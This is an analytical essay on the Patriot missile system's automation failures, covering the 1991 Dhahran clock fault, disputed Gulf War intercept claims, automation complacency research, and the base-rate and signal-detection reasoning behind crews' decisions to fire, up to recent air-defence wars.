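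Twelve years later he gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A few days afterwards, a warrant officer from the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The Army Research Laboratory published a version by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco in 2005.

The prediction is hard to check, because the 2005 version discusses the Iraq shootdowns and cites research from after 1992. The best contemporary evidence, the Hawley report of 1994 on work done between October 1992 and September 1993, broadly supports his story. He wrote then that developers had generally failed to allow for the human effects of automation, that operators would lose track of the situation and lose their skills, and that these problems would show most in critical events. He also cited a warning that operators can easily forget which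 mode an automated system is in. By his later account, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case may have forgotten the system's mode.

The 1994 report does not, however, predict that the computer would mistake a jet for a missile. It also suggests that good decision aids might let lower-level operators manage with less training if more skilled controllers above them made the harder decisions. As a remedy, Hawley proposed a range of settings between semi-automatic and automatic. Operators might, for example, identify tracks largely by hand and leave the engagement to the machine. He acknowledged that he had no evidence this would work. He planned to test it on a simulator, but the contract ended for lack of funds before his team finished building the simulator.

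A warning of this kind is easy to set aside. Hawley concedes that his field is good at predicting which kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when and how often. A developer in 1992 would have been weighing an error of unknown likelihood against a weapon that seemed to have just succeeded in war.

### Ding's rival account

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the main cause of such accidents is the way armed forces buy software. They usually follow a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end. Hazards that operators would have spotted go unnoticed, and changes are by then so expensive that awkward controls and faults found in testing stay in place. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so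 sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

One of Ding's examples is the Patriot failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, when a battery did not engage a Scud that hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains the fault. After detecting a possible Scud, the computer used the target's speed and the time to predict where it would appear next, and processed only echoes from that area, called the range gate. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer lost a little precision when it converted the count, because its registers held only 24 bits. The error grew the longer the system stayed on.

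| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the range gate had shifted by half its width and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

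Ding argues that a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors caused the failure, and that a better organisational culture could not have prevented it. He is right about the crew, because the fault gave them no target to assess and nobody had told them how long they could safely run the system. Under the three conditions, the crew did not over-trust the system, because they had no access to evidence of the fault.

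His larger claim fits the chronology less well. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. It released corrected software five days later, on 16 February. It modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so rigid development was hardly the obstacle. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but gave no figure, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. They had not used the Israeli data to calculate the limit, which simple proportion puts at 20 hours. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the corrected tape reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. GAO found that it arrived in Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack, and that officials blamed wartime transport for the delay.

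The message of 21 February would probably have prevented the accident if it had also told crews to restart the system every few hours. Culture also affected who found the fault. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, while American commanders refused them because they feared causing a shutdown. Dhahran is therefore a good example of a known fault that did not reach the crew, and better organisation could probably have prevented the accident.

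Ding's evidence on the 2003 shootdowns is stronger. He cites congressional auditors who reported in 1983 that the Army had gone ahead with producing Patriot although tests had found major problems. He also quotes the Defense Science Board, which was "puzzled" that exercises had shown poor performance in identifying friendly aircraft but no robust fix had followed. That fault concerned telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, while the test findings Hawley stresses also concerned identifying the type of object being tracked, so two separate weaknesses seem to have remained after testing.

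Ding and Hawley differ most over what a better crew could have done. Ding thinks more experienced operators would not have reduced the risk much, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. This is plausible for the Tornado loss, where the operators had about a minute and no wider air picture. It is less convincing for the night of the F/A-18 loss, when another crew with orders to launch looked at the flight data and held fire.

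Ding and Hawley largely agree on acquisition, but Ding interviewed Hawley and relies heavily on his writing, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hawley complains of an "irreversible waterfall" in military purchasing. Ding's evidence for the alternative is a planning tool that the US Air Force developed with constant feedback from users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the tool's programmers fixed an outage within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and the tool scheduled flights, which is a very different task from choosing targets.

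Earlier feedback from operators might have produced better software, and more candid training might have helped crews cope with the software they had. How much the training would have helped depends on whether operators who know about a classification fault can catch it in time. The Army had assumed they could but never tested this.

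## How past success builds trust

According to Hawley, the Army felt little urgency about Patriot's known faults because the system had come out of the 1991 Gulf War with a reputation for hitting almost everything it fired at. Much of that reputation was undeserved, and even a true record of hitting targets would have been poor evidence that friendly aircraft were safe from the system.

### The record of 1991

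No army had used a ballistic missile defence in combat before 1991. About 80 of Iraq's modified Scud missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of them, often in view of television cameras. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush visited the Massachusetts plant where Raytheon built the missile and said, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*.

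The official figures for Patriot's performance then fell. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues reviewed the dispute in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999), after serving on a panel set up under the American Physical Society. Most of the figures below appear in their article.

| Date | Success against the Scuds engaged | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 41 of 42 (98%) | President Bush |
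| March 1991 | 96% | US Army |
| May 1991 | 69% | US Army |
| April 1992 | 59% (about 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel) | US Army |
| April 1992 | 25%, counting only warhead kills held with high confidence | US Army |
| September 1992 | 9%, counting only cases with strong evidence | GAO |
| 1993 | At most one Scud over Israel | Israel's former defence minister and its wartime chief of staff |

The 9 per cent counts only the Scuds for which there was evidence of success, such as a recovered missile with Patriot fragments in it. That is about four Scuds, and the true success rate may have been higher. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could say precisely how well Patriot had done, because the Army had not collected the data. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* is harsher, finding little evidence that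 Patriot hit more than a few Scuds. It also records that the Army told an April 1992 hearing it knew, without scientific proof, that Patriot had delivered "a miracle performance".

Crews and commanders had believed the Patriots were hitting their targets partly because of what they saw. The Patriot missiles of 1991 exploded near their targets, so a flash in the sky showed only that a Patriot had gone off. The operator's console also displayed a symbol that people took for a kill if an interceptor's signal cut out when the computer expected it to detonate. The computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed to do damage. On the first day that Patriots operated in Israel, the batteries reported hits on missiles that flew on and exploded on the ground.

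The Army's later analysis had a similar weakness. It counted a warhead as destroyed if nobody had reported damage, but in Saudi Arabia only one engineer surveyed the damage, covering about a third of the engagements and arriving days or weeks afterwards. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched.

Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis also examined television tapes. A news camera takes 30 frames a second, and a Scud travels tens of metres between frames, so no tape can show whether an interceptor burst within the 5 to 10 metres needed for a kill. Postol and Lewis therefore looked for misses too large to be in doubt. They counted an attempt as a clear miss if the gap between the warhead and the Patriot's fireball was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Postol told Congress that all but two to four of roughly 25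 attempts had missed by hundreds of metres.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who defended the Army's claims, objected that the explosion will appear behind the Scud on tape even when the interceptor has hit it. Sullivan and colleagues agreed but thought the misses were too large for this to matter, and they found the other technical objections mostly unconvincing. Zimmerman and two co-authors, one of them the Raytheon engineer Robert Stein, disputed the review in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). Supporters of Patriot also pointed out that dozens of Scuds had fallen around inhabited areas without catastrophic damage, but light damage does not prove interception, because some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds. The critics' case that the hit rate was low is much stronger, though no one can determine the exact rate because recordings are missing.

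### A phantom counted as a hit

On 18 January 1991 a Patriot battery near Dhahran received credit for the first successful intercept of a Scud, but there was no Scud, as Iraq did not fire ballistic missiles at that theatre until two days later. The Department of Defense's post-war review, *False Alarms and False Targets*, counts 20 false targets on Patriot radars between 18 and 23 January. Batteries launched 22 or 24 missiles at them. Stray signals from airborne warning aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars and other equipment entered through the open back of the Patriot radar, and flawed software processed them as targets.

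False alarms normally make people trust a system less. Parasuraman and Riley's widely cited paper *Humans and Automation* (1997) identifies them as a common reason people neglect automated systems. In January 1991, however, the crews had no sign that an alarm was false, because the console could show a probable kill whether or not anything had been there, and no missile arrived afterwards to contradict it. A false alarm could therefore be recorded as a success, and the Department of Defense found only one document from the time that correctly called the reports of 18 January erroneous.

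The Army learned from these episodes during the war, changing the software and fitting makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars. At the start of the air campaign, computers directed the batteries' fire and soldiers had no part in the decision. Units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to shoot. Oddly, the Army still came away from the war with more faith in the automatic mode, according to Hawley.

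Hawley also mentions near misses with friendly aircraft, but the evidence for these is weaker. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), an item on a military news site, says that American electronic-warfare aircraft tested their equipment as they flew north and triggered a hostile response from Patriots below, but none were shot down. It cites no source, though the Department of Defense's finding about jamming pods makes the story plausible. No public evidence shows how close any of these aircraft came to being hit.

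### From reputation to doctrine

Hawley writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that this self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. According to his 2007 report, the organisation's culture came to emphasise "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

Steven Hildreth, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, traced the official claims for the 1992 hearing in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. He found that belief in Patriot's success had also helped to justify requests for money to improve it and for a missile defence of the United States. He noted that the Army had assessed only whether Patriot destroyed Scud warheads. It had not tried to answer other questions, including why the system had "launched automatically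 against false targets", the omitted question that bears most directly on the shootdowns of 2003.

The Army's trust may have had sources other than pride. The Defense Science Board attributes the training to the heavy missile attacks for which Patriot's largely automatic protocol was designed, in which crews would have had to rely on the software. An army could adopt that policy without any past victory. The timing gives some support to Hawley's explanation, since the Army embraced the automatic mode only after 1991, but Patriot was also taking on missile defence in that period, which requires more automation. Both causes probably contributed, and nobody has separated their effects.

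### Hits and false alarms are different measurements

A warning system's detection rate is the share of real missiles that it reports, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tracks that it reports as missiles. Neither can be calculated from the other. A system that labelled every object in the sky a missile would have a perfect detection rate, but it would endanger everyone flying. Intercepted Scuds, however many there were, are therefore evidence about detection and the interceptor's aim, but not about false alarms, which can only be measured on harmless tracks, such as those of friendly aircraft.

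Suppose someone had kept a record of 1,000 friendly tracks and it showed no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the tracks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* tracks without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the "rule of three", *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 tracks without an error, the upper limit on *p* is 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the next 10,000 friendly tracks would produce about 30 errors.

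These numbers are illustrative, but the rule shows how much testing would be needed for a real war. The coalition flew 41,000 flights in 2003. To be confident that the error rate was below one in 41,000, the Army would have needed about 123,000 friendly tracks without a mistake, assuming that errors are independent and that the test resembles the war. Patriot's errors came in clusters, when several radars or jammers were interfering with one another, so a long run without errors in quiet conditions would have been much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

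A low false-alarm rate can also mislead when threats are rare. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of friendly tracks for missiles. If one track in 1,000 is a missile, 100,000 tracks will include 100 missiles and 99,900 friendly tracks. The system will correctly identify 99 of the missiles and mistake about 100 friendly tracks for missiles. Its missile warnings are therefore right only about half the time, although it classifies 99.9 per cent of all tracks correctly.

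The Defense Science Board puts the actual ratio in 2003 at about 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. The table applies the same invented detection and false-alarm rates to three situations.

| Friendly tracks for each missile | Correct warnings per 100 missiles | False warnings | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (an imagined mass missile attack) | 99 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
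| 999 (the example above) | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 4,000 (the ratio of flights to missiles in 2003) | 99 | 400 | 20% |

When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy targets by 4,000 to one, the system's warnings will be right 99 per cent of the time only if it mislabels no more than one friendly aircraft in 400,000. The same software can therefore deserve almost complete trust during a mass attack but very little while a strike force is flying home.

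The comparison with Iraq is rough, because the number of flights is not the number of tracks and Patriot's real error rates are secret. Nine of the eleven targets that American batteries engaged were missiles, so their shots were right far more often than the 20 per cent in the hypothetical example. Either Patriot's software was better than the hypothetical software, or the crews and their rules kept many of its errors from leading to shots. Reports of hundreds of false missile tracks suggest that the crews and rules were at least part of the reason.

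### What steady performance does to checking

Operators judge a machine's reliability from their experience of using it rather than by calculating the odds, and experiments show how that judgement can go wrong. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The experimenters measured how well the participants caught the malfunctions that the routine missed.

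For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, while for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changeable one. Some of the constant routines had low reliability, so consistency seems to have mattered as well as the level of reliability. When participants only had to monitor the routine, without the steering and fuel tasks, they caught failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

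That last result suggests that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention. People with several tasks look less often at the one that seems to be running well without them. In their review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency arises when operators have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A Patriot crew handling launchers, radio calls and reports during a raid is in that situation.

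Automation in the laboratory usually fails much more often than a fielded weapon does. Later experiments came closer to real conditions by testing whether people noticed a single failure over three sessions. Realistically high reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. People cope especially badly with the first error after a long run of correct performance, when they have had no reason to expect one. Psychologists call this the "first-failure effect". In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared a first failure in which the machine gave wrong advice with one in which it gave none.

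Not all of this is clearly complacency. Someone with three jobs and a reliable assistant ought to check the assistant less often, and will sometimes miss an error as a result. A missed failure proves over-trust only if a sensible person would have looked more often than the participant did. This defence is convincing for participants whose automated routine was consistently good, but less so for those whose routine was consistently poor, because they had every reason to keep checking.

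The experiments are also a limited guide to the events of 2003. Their participants became complacent within half an hour, through their own use of a machine. A lieutenant aged 25 in 2003 was about 13 during the Gulf War, so any confidence based on Patriot's use against Scuds in 1991 had to come from instructors, commanders and manuals. Patriot also behaved inconsistently once the invasion began. If the 1993 result applies here, the false tracks should have made crews more watchful as the weeks passed. The Tornado was lost in the first days and some crews held their fire in April, but a handful of cases cannot establish a trend.

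### Long quiet watches

When General Vane asked for help after the shootdowns, he described a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists call the effect of this boredom the vigilance decrement, in which people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. Researchers have observed it in partly automated train driving, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions. It comes from monotony, so it can affect someone who does not trust the machine at all.

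This seems to conflict with the 1993 finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Task length may explain the difference, since those sessions lasted 30 minutes and an air defence watch lasts for hours.

The crews in the two 2003 shootdowns noticed the tracks and reacted to them, so vigilance loss poorly explains what happened. They had trouble judging whether the tracks were what the computer had labelled them. Hawley better explains the link between the boredom and the panic. Operators who have been watching passively lose their sense of what is in the air and what the system is doing about it. When an alarm comes, even a fully alert crew may have no basis for overruling the system until they rebuild that picture.

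### When a good record is a good reason

Relying on a system because it has worked before is often rational. A crew that re-examined every correct classification would have less time for the doubtful ones. But a good record justifies this reliance only if it covers the kind of error that matters, under similar conditions and over enough cases to reveal a rare failure, and if someone was able to tell when the system failed.

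By the end of the 2003 war, reliance on Patriot to recognise and track real ballistic missiles may have met that standard, at least for the slow Iraqi missiles it had faced. But nine engagements are few, and by the rule's exact formula, nine successes out of nine are still compatible with a failure rate of 28 per cent. Reliance on Patriot not to fire on friendly aircraft did not meet the standard. Its celebrated record was against Scuds, the software had changed several times since, and in 1991 the console could register a shot at nothing as a probable kill. Hawley's own rule is that trust should grow in small steps from experience and always be specific to the situation, so that crews learn when the system needs a closer look.

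The crews may have had no evidence that the software was unreliable around friendly aircraft, but the armed forces did. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* (Arms Control Association, 2003) that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint exercise in March 2000 and made simulated engagements of friendly forces in another in April 2002. On 9 April 2003, a week after the loss of the F/A-18, the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency told Congress that the intercept data still needed evaluation but Patriot's latest combat record was "very, very good".

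## How the demand for speed shapes the decision to fire

The RAF board that investigated the loss of the Tornado found that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley quotes a version that ends in "trusting the system without question", which is much harsher, since a crew can trust a system and still query it when something looks odd. He gives no source for the wording, but it may come from the Army's classified inquiries, as several of his other quotations do. The Army's investigators shared information with the British board, so the two versions may have the same origin.

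The Army told crews to react quickly and engage early, which meant firing on little evidence. It also told them to trust the system, and so to give the computer's label a lot of weight. A crew could follow either instruction without the other, and either can lead to a wrongful shot.

### How speed became the normal setting

The Army first told Patriot units not to use automatic mode. By 2002 its manual had made automatic the default, according to Kahn and colleagues. They quote the manual's explanation that crews have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. That reason does not apply to aircraft or anti-radiation missiles, and the quoted passage does not show that the Army wanted the computer to fire at those on its own.

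The default also does not show which mode the batteries were using in the two shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode. Bertuccelli (2004) reports a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode, in a student presentation at MIT titled *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*.

A weapon's default matters most when the crew run out of time to decide. In automatic mode, the missile launches unless they stop it, even if they are still looking for a reason to do so.

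The self-defence rules also saved time by removing the need for permission. A crew who believed an anti-radiation missile was coming at them could fire without calling headquarters, even if they had time to call.

Training also accustomed crews to the pace of missile defence. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow the wider air picture had "atrophied". Officers trained this way would probably have responded to any alarm as they had learned to respond to a Scud, even when they had more time to decide.

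### Where the seconds go

Bertuccelli puts the flight time of Iraq's Al Hussein missile at six to seven minutes and that of the shorter-range Al Samoud at three to four. He divides the work before an interceptor launch into three steps: about 20 seconds to detect the missile and pass on the warning, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer and assistant to verify and identify the track, and about 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. Together these take 50 to 100 seconds, or between a fifth and just over half of an Al Samoud's flight.

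The interceptor then needs time to reach its target. The Defense Science Board notes that in 2003 the coalition also wanted to hit missiles high up because it feared chemical warheads. A higher interception has to happen earlier.

The 10 to 60 seconds for identification is the only part of the process that can be shortened much, because machines and procedures determine how long the rest takes. All the human checking has to happen in that time.

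| Step | What the crew need | What happens when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the track | A symbol or an alert | The step survives, because the computer does most of it |
| Query IFF | A few seconds | The step survives |
| Consult headquarters | A working link, a free officer at the other end and time for a reply | Crews drop it first |
| Compare the track with its flight history, friendly routes and known enemy weapons | A page of data, background knowledge and time for the track to develop | The comparison shrinks to a glance, then disappears |
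| Decide | A judgement of all the evidence | The crew accept or reject the computer's label |

This order is inferred from what each step requires, because no public record gives the timing of the steps in a real Patriot engagement. The events of 2003 fit it reasonably well. The crew that shot down the Tornado queried its IFF, had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and did not wait to see how the track developed. In the F/A-18 case, Riggs's sources said that the missiles launched before anyone could read the target's speed.

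Crews short of time still send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query because it is quick, but a valid reply is much stronger evidence that an aircraft is friendly than silence is that it is hostile. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode of IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. A crew that drops every other check therefore relies on the lack of a reply to identify an enemy, although the equipment often failed to reply for innocent reasons.

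Waiting is also a way to check the computer's classification, and for the Tornado it was probably the best one available. A missile homing on a radar has to keep flying towards it, whereas an aircraft coming in to land soon turns or levels off. The Tornado resembled a missile only as it began its descent, and the Ministry of Defence summary concludes that the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The crew could have saved the aircraft without distrusting the computer, by waiting a little longer to decide so that the computer could correct itself.

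How much longer they could have waited depends on how long they had to decide, which is disputed. If the British figure of one minute includes the 20 seconds Bertuccelli gives for preparing the launcher, about 40 seconds remained for checks. Hawley's figure of less than ten seconds is shorter than that preparation alone, so it can be right only if the launcher was already prepared or if he was timing a later part of the engagement.

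### How much evidence is enough

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as reading radar screens, separates two influences on the decision to fire. Sensitivity is how well the crew and their equipment can tell threats from friendly forces. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the crew fire. If two crews have the same skill and equipment, the one with the lower threshold will miss fewer missiles but shoot at more friendly forces.

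The theory measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the track is a threat divided by the probability of seeing it if the track is a friend. A ratio of 5 means the evidence is five times as likely if the track is a threat, and a ratio of 0.2 means it is five times as likely if the track is a friend.

The best threshold follows from comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the track is a threat, given everything the crew know, *W* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of a missed threat. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Firing is the better choice when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *W*/*M*. By Bayes' rule, *p*/(1 − *p*) equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by the number of threats per friend in the sky. Rearranging gives the rule that the crew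 should fire when the likelihood ratio exceeds

**(friends ÷ threats) × (cost of a wrong shot ÷ cost of a missed threat).**

This version ignores any gain from correct choices, and it assumes that an interceptor always hits.

| Friends for each threat | How much worse a missed threat is than a wrong shot | Threshold | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 times | 2 | Fire if the evidence favours "threat" by more than two to one |
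| 100 | 1,000 times | 0.1 | Fire even if the evidence favours "friend", up to ten to one |
| 4,000 (the ratio of flights to missiles in 2003) | 50 times | 80 | Fire only on strong evidence |
| 4,000 | 1,000 times | 4 | Fire on fairly weak evidence |
| 1 (an imagined mass attack) | 50 times | 0.02 | Fire at almost anything |

The second row is more extreme than it looks, because friends already outnumber threats by 100 to one. A track whose own evidence favours "friend" by ten to one is therefore a friend with odds of 1,000 to one. A commander who holds that a missed threat is 1,000 times worse than a wrong shot has accepted up to 1,000 wrong shots to stop one missile, though few commanders would put it that way.

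The rule also shows that a crew can be right to act on a warning they think is probably false. In the invented example in the previous section, with 4,000 friendly tracks for each missile, only one missile warning in five was correct. If the crew cannot learn more in time, they should fire on such a warning whenever a missed missile is more than four times as bad as a wrong shot.

The threshold for firing then depends on how many people each kind of error would kill. Bertuccelli guesses that a missed missile could kill thousands and a wrong shot fewer than ten. The Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 people, 14 times the Tornado's crew of two. If only deaths count and friends outnumber threats by 4,000 to one, a warhead like that one justifies firing when the evidence is about 286 times as likely to come from a threat as from a friend. For a chemical warhead that might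 kill 1,000 people, the threshold falls to 8. Fear of chemical weapons could thus have cut the evidence a crew needed by a factor of about 36, even with the same radar, software and people.

An anti-radiation missile threatens the few soldiers at the battery, its radar and whatever the radar was protecting, but it is unlikely to kill thousands. It was also very unlikely to appear in a war in which no Iraqi aircraft flew. For both reasons, the threshold for firing at one should have been much higher than for ballistic missiles. The Army could have kept its readiness to fire at ballistic missiles and still demanded far more evidence before a shot at an apparent anti-radiation missile. The broad classification criteria and the self-defence rules instead made it easier to fire.

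The formula treats the evidence as fixed, but a real crew can often get more by waiting. Suppose the same warning has a one-in-five chance of being right, and that waiting 20 seconds would let the crew recognise nine out of ten friends but add a 5 per cent chance that a real missile gets through. If the harm from a wrong shot counts as 1, firing at once has an expected harm of 0.8. Waiting has an expected harm of 0.08 from friends who remain unrecognised, plus 0.01 times the harm from a missed missile. Waiting is the better choice unless a missed missile is more than 72 times as bad as a wrong shot. These numbers are invented too, but they show that an argument for firing now rather than never is much weaker as an argument for firing now rather than in 20 seconds.

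### Telling a low threshold from automation bias

Commanders largely determine how much evidence a crew needs before firing. They estimate how many threats to expect, decide how bad each kind of mistake would be and write the rules of engagement accordingly. If they set the threshold low, a crew who weigh all the evidence correctly will sometimes shoot down a friendly aircraft. Their mistake does not come from automation bias, but from outside it looks the same as one made by a crew who simply believed the screen.

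The two explanations predict different behaviour in other situations.

| Situation | Crew with a low threshold | Crew with automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| The computer wrongly labels a real missile "friend", and other evidence shows a threat | They tend to fire | They hold fire |
| A person, rather than the computer, supplies an equally reliable warning | They behave as before | They check more and fire less |
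| Commanders announce that a wrong shot is now much more costly | They demand more evidence | They change little, unless the order also makes them check |
| Strong evidence contradicts a "hostile" label | They hold fire | They often fire anyway |

A low threshold for firing produces more wrong shots but fewer missed threats. Automation bias can increase both errors, because crews repeat whichever error the computer makes. The two effects are therefore easiest to tell apart when the computer wrongly labels a threat as a "friend".

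A record of which data pages the crew opened would be of limited help, because an officer has no reason to open a page if their threshold for firing is so low that nothing on the page could change the decision.

The 2003 record does not show whether low firing thresholds or automation bias better explains the crews' decisions, because American batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas, and no public case shows what a crew did when the software identified a real missile as a friend. The crew that shot down the Tornado queried the track and followed the rules, which fits a low threshold. They had also learned to trust the system and had little practice in spotting false alarms, which fits automation bias. Both very likely played a part, since Army training encouraged both.

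Bertuccelli suspected that signal detection theory does not fully describe the situation of Patriot crews. False tracks had appeared on their screens, yet the crews seemed neither to raise their thresholds nor to lose trust, and he asked why they still put the system in automatic mode. He suggested that a fuller model would need to include time and pressure. One answer is that the crews did not choose the default or the rules of engagement, so they had few ways to act on private doubts about a launch. Riggs's reports of crews who saw missile tracks in April and held their fire also suggest that some crews adjusted when they had the chance.

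### The case for speed

The best argument for speed and automation is the saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one. At Bertuccelli's 10 to 60 seconds per identification, a single crew working without a pause could identify two to twelve tracks in two minutes, so even at the fastest rate any further missiles arriving in that time would go unexamined. Hawley, the Army's most persistent critic on this subject, accepts this argument and writes that the automatic mode was, in a sense, built to meet such attacks.

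In *47 Seconds From Hell*, an article reposted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, the analysts Clark and Gunzinger propose stopping most incoming weapons at 10 to 40 nautical miles, a distance a supersonic missile can cross in under a minute. They accept that machines would then make the decisions, and they reject the assumption that people manage such a battle better.

In recent wars, air defence crews have faced large attacks with little time to respond. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Three days later Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the defence of the base in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025). About 44 American soldiers with two Patriot batteries had stayed to protect it, alongside Qatari crews. He asked his audience to imagine being the tactical director, a lieutenant aged 25 or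 26 with about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail". He believed the defence was the largest single Patriot engagement in American history, and he acknowledged reports that something had got through.

Crews can do well at this speed, as they did at Al Udeid, but the circumstances there made the decision easier. Warnings of an attack had been arriving since the morning, most people had left the base, and headquarters had ordered the batteries to point north. Any fast objects coming from that direction were very likely to be Iranian missiles, so the crews had done much of their deciding before the radar detected anything. The crew that shot down the Tornado faced nearly the reverse, with many friendly aircraft in the sky and almost no information from outside.

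The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was far larger. The Gulf states reported stopping more than 2,150 aerial threats in the first six days, about a quarter of them ballistic missiles and most of the rest drones, according to Asianet Newsable's *GCC Defenses Blaze as 2,000+ Iranian Missiles, 1500 Drones Shot Down* (2026). Nearly three quarters of the interceptions came in the first 72 hours, an average of about 22 an hour across six countries. Attacks come in bursts, so the peak rate would have been higher. By June the total had passed 7,000, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026).

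The Emirati defences did well by the defence ministry's own count. The Media Line's *UAE Tallies 189 Ballistic Missiles and 941 Drones Since Iran’s Retaliation Began* gives the ministry's figures for early March 2026. The defences destroyed 175 of the 189 ballistic missiles, while 13 fell into the sea and one landed in the country. Of the 941 drones, 65 got through. The ministry counted three dead and 78 people with minor injuries. Without fast and largely automated defences, the toll would surely have been much higher.

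A commander who has seen an apartment building hit by a weapon that air defences missed will not easily be persuaded to hold fire for 20 more seconds. Ynetnews' *‘Birthday gift for Putin’* (2026) reports that a Russian missile and drone attack on 7 October 2026 killed at least 21 people, 15 of them in one apartment building in the town of Pryluky. Ukraine's defences stopped 161 targets that night, but Russian weapons still hit 18 places, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia hits 18 locations across Ukraine despite air defenses neutralizing 161 targets* (2026).

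These deaths justify a low threshold for firing at real missiles, but they are poor evidence that slow human decisions let the missiles through. Fakti.bg's *Particularly Vile Tactic* reports that in another large raid, Ukraine shot down 79 cruise missiles but only three of 27 ballistic ones. President Zelensky said that ballistic missiles were harder to intercept and that Ukraine's defences depended on supplies from its partners. In the Gulf, Qatar stopped 97 per cent of missiles but only 72 per cent of drones, and Bahrain stopped 86 per cent of missiles and 71 per cent of drones. Propeller drones are far slower than ballistic missiles, so they should have been easier to stop if decision time had been the main limit. The comparison is rough, because countries count differently and the totals do not separate shots the computer fired from shots a person ordered.

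A shortage of interceptors also makes needless shots more harmful. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reports that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have run down stocks of Patriot missiles. A battery that fires at a false target may lack a missile for the next real one, even if it hits nobody. Friendly fire also remains a danger in crowded skies. In the first week of the Iran war, a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15s, according to The National's *Iran's 'fire and revenge' attacks falter against Gulf air defences* (2026), though that was a pilot's mistake and not an automated battery's.

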